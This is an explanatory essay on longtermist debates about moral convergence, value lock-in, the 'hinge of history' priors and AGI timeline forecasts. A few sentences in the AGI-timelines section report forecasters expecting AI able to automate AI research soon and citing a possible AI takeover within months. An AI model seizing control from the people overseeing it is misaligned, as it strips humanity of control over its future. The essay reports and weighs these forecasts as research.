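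Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but this agreement is only a limited reason for optimism, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of desires can support the same hospitals. But with much better technology, the first might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless.

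People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their values could move much further apart as they do more. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres end up at most twenty metres apart, but if they walk 100 miles in directions that differ by ten degrees, they end up 17 miles apart.

Another reason for optimism is moral progress, such as the end of legal slavery and the spread of democracy. However, today's values shaped the people who now judge that values have improved. The trend may also have depended on who won the Second World War and the Cold War, or on an economy that needed human workers. And groups that suffered injustice often won reforms by protesting and striking. Farmed animals can't do this, and factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Digital minds designed never to complain would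 be in a similar position.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, very intelligent minds might come to agree about ethics as they do about arithmetic. The values they agreed on wouldn't have to be ours, so realism could be a reason to expect our values to disappear.

It also wouldn't guarantee that anyone acted on the truth. Some philosophers think that a sincere moral belief always motivates a person at least a little. If so, people might avoid learning truths that would require them to make sacrifices. Others think people can accept that they ought to give to charity yet feel no urge to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the moral truth to seem strange or even alien to most people, which would make both problems worse.

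If moral realism is false, people could still agree because they share a human starting point. But even two people who decided that only pleasure mattered would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect them to reach the same answers by reflecting separately.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which probably cause much of today's disagreement. But people could choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians mostly do with human advisers. People also might not act on the values they expect they would reach through reflection. Someone might suspect that years of reflection would lead them to give their money to strangers, but still spend some of it now on a birthday present for their partner.

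Great wealth might make people more generous, since even the very rich eventually run out of things to buy for themselves, but the evidence so far is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. The patient investors who end up with most of the wealth needn't be generous either, since they could be saving for a religion or to own as many galaxies as possible.

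These arguments cast much more doubt on complete agreement than on partial agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, so in their view even small disagreements could make the future much worse than it could have been. Most people might still come to agree that torture is wrong and that digital minds have rights, and this alone would change many of today's values.

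### Bargains between people who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Both sides can get nearly everything they want if one of them needs relatively little, as in Shulman and Bostrom's split between humans and digital minds. People who want a comfortable version of ordinary human life could take the Milky Way, and people who want as much happiness as possible could take every other galaxy within reach. Groups can sometimes share the same resources too. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society whose members had both. The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* raises the possibility of a similar deal between people who want the future to keep recognisably human values and people who hope for very different successors.

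Trade works badly when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two religions that each want every galaxy to worship their own god have little to offer each other, and either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist. Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless an animal lover pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into this problem deeply, but think carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future.

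The result would also depend on when people bargained and who had power. People who would accept a modest share today might want every galaxy they could get once they were extremely rich. If only a few people held power, few moral views would be represented, and a majority could ban things that only a minority valued. Bargains could therefore preserve many of today's values, but mainly those whose supporters still had some power when they bargained.

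### What if nothing ever settles?

Competition and reflection might also keep changing values forever. Karnofsky answers that a society that wants to stay open has to keep avoiding permanence, because permanence has to be achieved only once. The table starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of entering a stable state, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Years from now | Constant chance, no way out | Chance halves every 1,000 years, no way out | Constant chance, but a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaving |
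|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 10,000 | 63 per cent | 18 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99 per cent | 18 per cent | 9 per cent |

The figures show the chance that society is in a stable state at each date. Society almost certainly reaches a stable state in the first case and probably never does in the second. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if states that now seem fairly likely became permanently unlikely, something about society would already have stabilised. That seems right, but the only stable feature might be a lasting protection against dictators, and everything else could keep changing.

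The third case is more damaging to the argument because its "stable" states last only a thousand years on average, so society keeps entering and leaving them. The argument works only if some states are nearly impossible to leave, which someone who expects endless change would deny. It therefore can't replace the argument that AI would make values last.

At 1 in 10,000 a year, society would also take about 6,900 years to reach an even chance of permanence. But digital minds could run much faster than human brains. If they ran a thousand times faster, and the chance depended on how many years they lived through, society would reach that point in about seven calendar years.

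### Should anything be permanent?

Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to guarantee some basic human rights for a very long time, or to let only approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, change an institution. Without such protection, the first ruler able to make his values permanent could end the debate for everyone else. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox": some institutions and ideas have to become permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

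Making today's values permanent would risk making people's mistakes permanent too. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors we can't yet see. A charter written in 1900 would not have covered factory farms, and one written in 2040 might protect every human but leave out digital minds.

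Protecting open debate seems safer than protecting any particular conclusion, but somebody would still have to decide who could take part. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that some ideas might spread because they are catchy rather than true, and then discourage people from thinking further. This could happen in a free debate even if everyone followed the rules.

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then work out what kind of future it wanted, however long that took. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. In the meantime, he wants free speech and a wide variety of cultures. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

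In his 2022 reply, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past, though he accepts that more of it probably wouldn't hurt. He worries more that any authority strong enough to limit competition for centuries could make its own values permanent, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this. He suspects that many people who want to regulate competition think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

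A reader in a discussion on Overcoming Bias asks why people shouldn't stay in a comfortable culture under less pressure to compete. The reply is that nobody knows how to stay "just a bit maladaptive", since only selection can stop a culture that has begun to drift. A long reflection would therefore need some other way to keep harmful habits from building up over the centuries.

Others doubt that the need is so urgent. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes the claims behind this comparison, including that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. If society isn't becoming more rigid, people can go on correcting their mistakes as they always have, and a long reflection doesn't need a special guardian.

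If values are becoming harder to change, whoever protected a period of moral reflection would have to be strong enough to stop a takeover but unwilling to carry one out. Several countries could share the job so that none had to be trusted alone, but any one of them might end the reflection by sending its own probes to the stars first.

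## Is it improbable in advance that we live at the most influential time?

If society is like cooling glass, people alive now have more power over the long run than almost anyone who comes after them. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". In a 2015 talk at Oxford he went further, saying that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the universe's history. His reason was that only we could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy, and we could destroy ourselves before doing so.

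Parfit never argued at length for the claim that we live at the most influential time. MacAskill describes two views of the future that could support it. In one, humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this or spread to other planets. In the other, a new technology, probably AI, will soon let whoever controls it make their values permanent. Both views imply that a few generations, including ours, will decide the course of a history that could last billions of years, and MacAskill thinks this should make us suspicious.

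### Spending and investing

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) measures a time's influence by how much expected good someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the average good across the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. His version of the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests this could mean being among the top million.

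Investing includes saving money and spending time recruiting more people who want to do good impartially. If investing counted toward a time's influence, earlier times would nearly always be more influential. Suppose $1,000 does one unit of good in 1900 and ten units in 2000. Someone in 1900 could invest the money at 3 per cent a year after inflation and leave about $19,000 to an heir in 2000, who could do 190 units of good with it. By that measure, 1900 would be 19 times as influential as 2000, although 2000 was the better time to spend the money.

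MacAskill chose this definition because he wants to know whether people who care about the long run should give now or later. At a return of 5 per cent a year, savings grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, their share of the economy also grows about sevenfold. Saving therefore looks better than spending unless today's opportunities are unusually good.

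The definition also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way to find this out, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Because influence is measured as good done per unit of resources, a quiet century with few people can be more influential than an eventful one with billions.

### One chance in a million

MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) makes an earlier version of the argument by counting centuries. He supposed that civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, until about when the last stars form, which gives an expected million centuries to come. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. This is a prior, meaning a probability that someone assigns before looking at the evidence.

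He later corrected the reasoning. If civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in *n*, so the figure of one in a million holds only if civilisation lasts a million centuries. He thinks the corrected claim is still the one to examine, because people who call this the hinge of history usually believe that an enormous future will follow if we act wisely.

The 2020 paper counts people instead. It relies on what Nick Bostrom named the Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. By this principle, the chance that you are one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, it is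 one in 100 million.

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. To find out how strong it must be, multiply the odds by the number of times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Starting from one in a million, evidence that favours the claim by 100,000 to 1 gives:

(1 ÷ 999,999) × 100,000 ≈ 0.1

Odds of 0.1 to 1 equal a probability of about 9 per cent. By comparison, a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance favours its conclusion by about 3 to 1, and 100 to 1 counts as decisive. MacAskill considers the arguments about AI and extinction informal, with little data and no well-understood mechanism behind them. He doesn't see why they should be much stronger evidence than the trial.

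A low prior isn't enough to discredit a claim, because unlikely things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe what we see when somebody deals one. If the cards came out in perfect order, though, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim resembles the perfect order because it also has an ordinary alternative explanation, that we have reasoned badly. People notice the events of their own time more than those of others. Anyone who wants the world to take extinction more seriously also has a motive to exaggerate the danger. Li Si, a philosopher who served the state of Qin, urged its ruler to conquer the other states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

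The 2019 post puts a rough number on this. If people in just one of the past hundred centuries would have had equally impressive reasons to think they lived at the most influential time, then such reasons turn up about 1 per cent of the time when the claim is false. They can therefore favour the claim by at most 100 to 1, which would raise a prior probability of one in a million to at most about one in 10,000.

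### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on a prior. If an educated European in 1600 had wanted to use their money to help people in the distant future, we would rather they had saved it for us than spent it. They couldn't have done anything about most threats to humanity's survival, and didn't know that most of them existed. They believed that witches could summon storms. They also regarded slavery as natural, so they might well have spent the money on something we would consider harmful.

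He thinks the same holds for more recent times, though less clearly. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how much it matters that future people exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If influence has risen because knowledge has, and knowledge keeps growing, later people should be able to do more good than we can with the same money. We still don't know, for example, how well civilisation would recover from a major disaster or how to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits. Parfit himself thought non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the decisive time is now.

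In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Carl Shulman disputes MacAskill's claim about how little people knew in the past. Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing discussed the dangers of intelligent machines from the start, and scientists worried about germ warfare decades before genetic engineering. Someone who took up these problems in 1960 would have had almost no competition, and the first person to work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. MacAskill conceded that his claim was too strong, "and probably just wrong". Influence per dollar could therefore fall while knowledge rises, if enough people start working on long-run problems.

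The argument also assumes that later people will have better values than ours, or at least values we would be happy to serve. MacAskill admits that if there is no moral truth to discover, Victorians who cared only about Victorian values would have done better to spend their money themselves. This is a minor worry if moral progress continues, but someone who expects competition to erode good values, or a dictator to make bad ones permanent, has a strong reason not to wait.

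### A future that might be short

The fullest published reply is Mogensen (2022), *The hinge of history hypothesis*. He is willing to work with the Self-Sampling Assumption, but he rejects the assumption that an astronomical number of people will exist, which MacAskill makes part of the hinge claim itself. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when our survival is uncertain. On MacAskill's wording, anyone who knew they lived at the hinge would also know that humanity would survive for a very long time. They would therefore have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant.

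Mogensen suggests claiming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Let *N* be the number of centuries left, including this one. If we knew *N*, the prior probability that ours is the most influential of them would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, the prior is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, which is very different from 1 divided by the average of *N*.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that history has a million centuries left. The wrong calculation uses the average number of centuries:

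1 ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1 in 900,000

The right one averages the chances:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 1 in 10

In an example that counts people, Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he was writing are the last generation. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is then at least 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

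The calculation is correct, but nearly all of the higher probability comes from futures in which nobody lives after us. That is fine for deciding whether to save, since there is no point in saving for people who will never exist. The calculation is less useful to someone who thinks that humanity has an even chance of surviving this century and then filling the galaxy, and that the survivors would owe their existence to us. That person thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that we are among the most influential people in a vast history. If every century in a long future is equally likely to be the most influential, our being among them is still as improbable as MacAskill says.

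MacAskill might try to strengthen his case by comparing us with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that nobody can send money to the past, so this comparison has little bearing on whether to spend or save. MacAskill also can't rely on it, because he thinks we are more influential than everyone before us.

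Mogensen's separate objection to the argument from rising influence is that the line between spending and investing is unclear. Recruiting altruists counts as investing, yet MacAskill suggests that someone in 1600 might have had direct influence by shaping a society's values through a religion. If investing meant any use of resources for the sake of a distant payoff, everything longtermists do for the far future would be investing, and they would have no choice to make between spending and investing.

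Even with a clear definition, the history might not be a reason to wait. Suppose that $1,000 spent directly did one unit of good in 1600, two in 1800 and four in 2000, and that $1,000 invested in each of those years did the same amount of good. Direct spending would have become four times as effective, but it would always have been as good as investing. MacAskill shows at most that the value of spending has risen, whereas a donor today needs to know how it compares with the value of saving. This objection does not affect the argument from low priors.

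### Why early times may be special

Our position may be surprising mainly because it is so early. Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, points out that if the future is long, we are among the tiny fraction of people who live at its beginning. By his rough figure, 10 per cent of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that this century is the most influential should therefore demand nearly as much evidence that we live this early.

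He concludes that anyone who finds all this too strange to believe should doubt that we are really early, perhaps because the future is short or because we live in a simulation of early history. Neither possibility is a reason to think that people who do live early lack influence. Shlegeris adds that the low prior also counts against saving. If money could grow for thousands of years, people at the beginning of history could have enormous influence by investing it, so by the same reasoning we should doubt that we are those people.

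Early people could have unusual influence because some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out in 2300, it can't die out in 5000, and if one set of values becomes permanent in 2300, people in 5000 can't replace it. In his comments on MacAskill's post, Toby Ord therefore prefers a prior that declines over time, so that an earlier time is more likely to be the most influential than a later one.

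The simplest version gives each century a fixed chance of a decisive event, provided that none has happened yet. At 1 per cent per century, the chance that the event happens in the *k*th century, counting ours as the first, is:

0.01 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹

The chance of being the most influential century is 1 per cent for ours, 0.37 per cent for the hundredth and about 4 in 10 million for the thousandth. If a million centuries had equal chances, ours would have a one-in-a-million chance, which is 10,000 times lower.

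Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which doesn't assume a particular rate. Under this rule, if something hasn't happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 in *n* + 2. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives 1 in 2,002. But Ord prefers to measure history in people rather than years. By his count, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the prior to about 5 per cent.

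The table shows how the same evidence would affect someone who began from each of the three priors per century.

| Strength of the evidence for the claim | Starting from 1 in a million | Starting from 1 in 2,002 | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 3 in a million | 0.15 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 100 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100,000 to 1 | 9 per cent | 98 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

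The columns describe slightly different claims. MacAskill points out that a decisive event could happen this century without making it the most influential, because we might be unable to affect the result. The higher priors are therefore somewhat too high for the hinge claim, though we would need to have very little influence over the result to cancel out a factor of 10,000.

A more serious problem is that nothing decisive seems to have happened so far. If the chance of a decisive event had been 1 per cent in every century since our species appeared, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one would be about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who accepts the 1 per cent figure must therefore think the danger is recent, and their reasons for thinking so, such as nuclear weapons and AI, are already evidence about our time. Ord's rule has a milder form of the same problem. It implies only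 about a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming this far without a decisive event, and he accepts that this counts against the rule.

MacAskill also objects that the rule's answer depends on when the counting starts. Someone who started counting 250 years ago, around the start of the industrial revolution, would get a chance of more than one in five for the next century. He adds that the rule gives the same chance to "some values become permanent this century" and "fascist values become permanent this century", even though the first must be more likely. Ord replies that each kind of event needs its own starting estimate, which the rule then adjusts as time passes. That seems reasonable, but it makes the answer depend mostly on the starting estimate.

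Giving every century an equal chance of being the most influential is also hard to defend. It treats the next century the same as one 90 million years from now, even though somebody might have settled everything important long before then. MacAskill agrees that earlier generations deserve more weight, but he prefers to treat this as evidence rather than change the prior. Whether the adjustment comes in the prior or afterwards matters less than its size, and he thinks Ord's is too extreme.

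Someone who can't decide between the priors could combine them. If they gave nine-tenths of their confidence to equal chances and a tenth to a 1 per cent chance per century, their combined prior would be about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than MacAskill's. Only someone almost certain that being early makes no difference would therefore keep a prior of one in a million, and even MacAskill isn't that certain. In 2019, after weighing the evidence, he put the chance at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he called this estimate "very made-up".

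### Most influential, or influential enough?

People often defend the hinge claim with arguments that support only a weaker claim. The strongest version, that ours is the most influential time ever, is the hardest to support because our time would have to be more influential than every later time as well as every earlier one. MacAskill's candidates for later hinges include the founding of a world government and the start of settlement around other stars. Our time could still be the most influential if decisive events tend to come early. But the arguments from MacAskill's critics only leave that possibility open and give no positive reason to choose this century over the next.

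It is much easier to show that we live at a more influential time than most. The prior chance that ours is in the top tenth of all centuries is one in ten, however many there are, and evidence favouring the claim by 100 to 1 would raise that to 92 per cent. MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in relevant ways, such as its rapid economic growth, and thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. His argument gives little reason to doubt this weaker claim. However, some people who fall back on it then say that our time is one of the handful that matter most, which is nearly as hard to show as the original claim. If there are a million centuries with equal chances, the prior chance that ours is in the top ten is only 1 in 100,000.

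A donor deciding whether our time is influential enough to act on needs to compare it only with times her money can reach. If she could pass money on for at most a thousand years, ours would be one of ten centuries, with a one in ten prior chance of being the best. MacAskill replies that one of the other nine is still probably better. That is true, but it isn't enough to justify waiting, because the money might never reach that century.

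In MacAskill's example, a person's savings grow to about seven times their original share of the world economy over 200 years. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that the money is lost or passes to someone with different aims, it has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting that long. The expected share is then about the same as it was at the start, so waiting is better than spending now only if people 200 years from now are more influential than we are. A chance that somebody makes their values permanent in the meantime would further weaken the case for waiting.

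Acting now also doesn't require much confidence that we live at the most influential time. MacAskill thinks even a 0.1 per cent chance could justify putting significant resources into preventing extinction and harmful lock-in, because so much is at stake. He favours having some longtermists try to influence the future directly now while others save or build up support for later.

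## What evidence would make this century distinctive?

Evidence about our own century could raise a low prior a great deal. The world economy can't sustain its current growth rate for long. AGI may arrive within decades, and it would bring the first workable means of making values permanent. The claim about growth is the best established, but it does the least to distinguish this century from others.

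### Growth that can't last

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, works out what would happen if this continued for another 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming:

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond its outer reaches in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Energy would run short even sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

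*More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses the objection that people could keep getting richer through creativity, without using more material. For example, a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But if the population stayed the same, the average income would have to be worth 3 × 10⁷⁰ times what it is now, and it is hard to imagine creative work becoming that much more valuable.

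So at most about 82 more centuries can match our rate of growth, unless long declines come between them. Suppose history lasts a million centuries and the most influential one must be among those 82, because new technologies mostly arrive while growth is fast. The chance that ours is the most influential then rises from one in a million to one in 82, slightly above the 0.1 to 1 per cent that MacAskill settled on in 2019. The chance doesn't rise if influence has nothing to do with growth.

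Karnofsky notes that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery starts four million years ago, yet 553 of its 654 pages cover the years since 1500. He acknowledges that such books may be biased towards the recent past.

*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* responds to a common reaction to its argument, "Call me in a few thousand years", by looking at history as an observer billions of years old would. To such an observer, our rate of growth has only just begun. This is a good reply to doubts that our era is unusual, but it gives no reason to think that the 21st century matters more than the 31st, because growth could fade so gradually that no single century stood out.

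Growth could also end in a catastrophe, or speed up until it hit the limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in about 20. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to the history of the world economy and found that the curve reached infinity this century. Infinite output is impossible, and others dispute the shape of the curve, but growth has certainly accelerated over the past few thousand years. For it to accelerate much further, something would probably have to replace human workers and inventors. So the growth argument singles out this century only if AGI arrives in it.

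### When could AGI arrive?

Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

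The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives predicted dates for it from two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

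Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about a "general AI system" that must pass several tests. One is a two-hour conversation with judges trying to catch it out, a test that the betting site Manifold repeats in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict, because it requires robotics, and too loose, because a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs or help automate scientific research.

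| Forecasters | Milestone | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in non-physical work | It arrives before 2100, which they think 80 per cent likely | 2050 |
| Same survey, superforecasters | AGI in non-physical work | Same condition, also 80 per cent likely | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
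| Metaculus | General AI system, including robotics | None | November 2030 |

The experts gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, these become about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The milestones the experts were asked about are also easier to reach than AGI as Finnveden and colleagues define it, which includes physical work and must cost no more than a human.

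Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project explained that its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. It also published a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo thinks AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. If the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19:

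log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

He treats a speed-up of 1.04, from a study by the evaluation group METR, as roughly the lowest plausible figure for today. From that figure, the same calculation gives 44 months. The doubling time matters more than the starting figure. If the gain doubled only once a year, even a programmer who was already twice as fast would have to wait more than four years. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, put the chance of reaching the milestone at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, lower than the estimates from the group's full model.

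Some forecasters have since moved to even earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a further update from the AI Futures Project after a new METR report. He puts the chance that AI able to automate all AI research will exist in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent, and says he disagrees with the group, whose own figure is presumably higher. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months.

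Past forecasting errors give some support to earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

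However, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests overstate AI's abilities because they use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real research tasks that AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied. Todd and Naam could both be right if AI is beating forecasts on tests but falling short of them in real work. Naam's kind of evidence is more relevant to the arrival of AGI, though a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

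### 2030, 2050 or the next century

The date of AGI affects how much people alive now can do about it. As a rough illustration, suppose that rules about AI last as long as national constitutions, half of which fail within 19 years, and that savings earn 5 per cent a year after inflation.

| AGI arrives in | Chance that a rule adopted in 2026 is still in force | Growth of savings from 2026 | People likely to be in charge |
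|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86 per cent | 1.2-fold | Mostly those in charge now |
| 2050 | 42 per cent | 3.2-fold | Mostly today's young adults |
| 2110 | 5 per cent | 60-fold | People not yet born |

If AGI arrives in 2030, decisions that companies and governments have already made will shape it, and money saved for later will probably come too late. The present looks most influential in this case, but people would also have the least time to learn what would help.

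If advanced AI arrives in 2050, this century is still distinctive, but this decade may not be. The people who write the rules in the 2040s will know much more about the systems they are regulating than we do now. Training those people could be better than trying to settle the rules for them.

If AGI arrives after 2100, the next century is more likely to be the decisive one. Ours could still matter because of nuclear war or engineered diseases, or because it leaves later generations with better or worse institutions. But most of the argument from AI would then support saving and research over urgent action. Given the experts' forecasts, it is therefore much more likely that this is a decisive century than that these few years are the decisive ones.

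AI could make the century distinctive even if no values ever became permanent. In the institute's survey, experts gave an average chance of 11 per cent that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to the rise of humans. Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in most important century* that this would be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world that humans run to one that they don't. He adds that if lock-in is a serious possibility, preventing it could be the most important thing anyone ever did. The future could then stay open for billions of years because of what people did this century.

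### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimated in 2025 that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that the future will be either wonderful or worthless, and each now has an even chance. The variance is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of the wonderful future. A fall of a third would take *p*(1 − *p*) from 0.25 to about 0.167, so an observer in 2100 would put the chance of the wonderful future at about 79 or 21 per cent, depending on how the century had gone.

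A third is a large share for one century. Only two-thirds is left for all later centuries, so at most two of them could remove as much on average. If a million centuries had equal shares, each would remove a millionth.

This estimate and MacAskill's earlier, more sceptical one measure different things. In 2019 and 2020 he asked how much good an altruist could do with a unit of resources. Much of the future could be settled in a century when altruists had little influence, if a few rulers or luck determined the outcome. He also seems to have changed his view of AI. In 2020 he considered the arguments about AI informal and weakly supported. By the time of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

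The new estimate depends heavily on AGI. In his Forethought essay, he cites a Metaculus forecast of a 90 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2100. If the whole reduction came from worlds with AGI, the variance in those worlds would have to fall by 37 per cent on average. Someone who accepted the 37 per cent figure but gave AGI only a 20 per cent chance this century would expect an overall fall of about 7 per cent, which would still be a lot for one century.

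MacAskill has no data to support the third claim, and the means of lock-in have never existed before, so nobody can check how often people use them. People with power usually try to keep it, which makes attempts at lock-in likely but is much weaker evidence of whether they would succeed.

He also suggests that an earlier century may already have shaped the outcome. If the United States develops superintelligence first and bases AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, some of the American founders' values could last for a very long time. But the founders couldn't have foreseen this, so their time would still not count as especially influential by his 2020 definition.

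### Would the effects last?

Most of what people do leaves no trace after a few centuries, and critics expect attempts to shape the far future to "wash out" in the same way. Christian Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). In his model, there is some chance each year that an unrelated event cancels the effect of an action. For example, a disaster we prevented might happen later anyway. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the effect lasts 1,000 years on average, which is very short compared with a billion years.

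But nobody knows the right rate, and even a small chance of a very low rate greatly raises the expected duration. If someone is 99 per cent sure that the rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, but gives a 1 per cent chance to a rate of one in a billion, the expected duration is about ten million years. Low rates matter even more if civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed, because its size then grows with the cube of time, and halving the yearly rate makes the total effect 16 times as large. Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to shape the far future can survive the objection, but that it may rest on small probabilities of enormous payoffs. Some people will therefore still doubt the case, because they distrust bets of this kind.

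Extinction is the usual exception, because a species that has died out doesn't come back, but MacAskill thinks another civilisation could take our place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50 per cent. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taking both figures as 50 per cent, it would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would be worth 75 per cent less than if nothing would replace us. Anyone who values it more highly than that has to judge which civilisations would be better, as they would when assessing an AI takeover.

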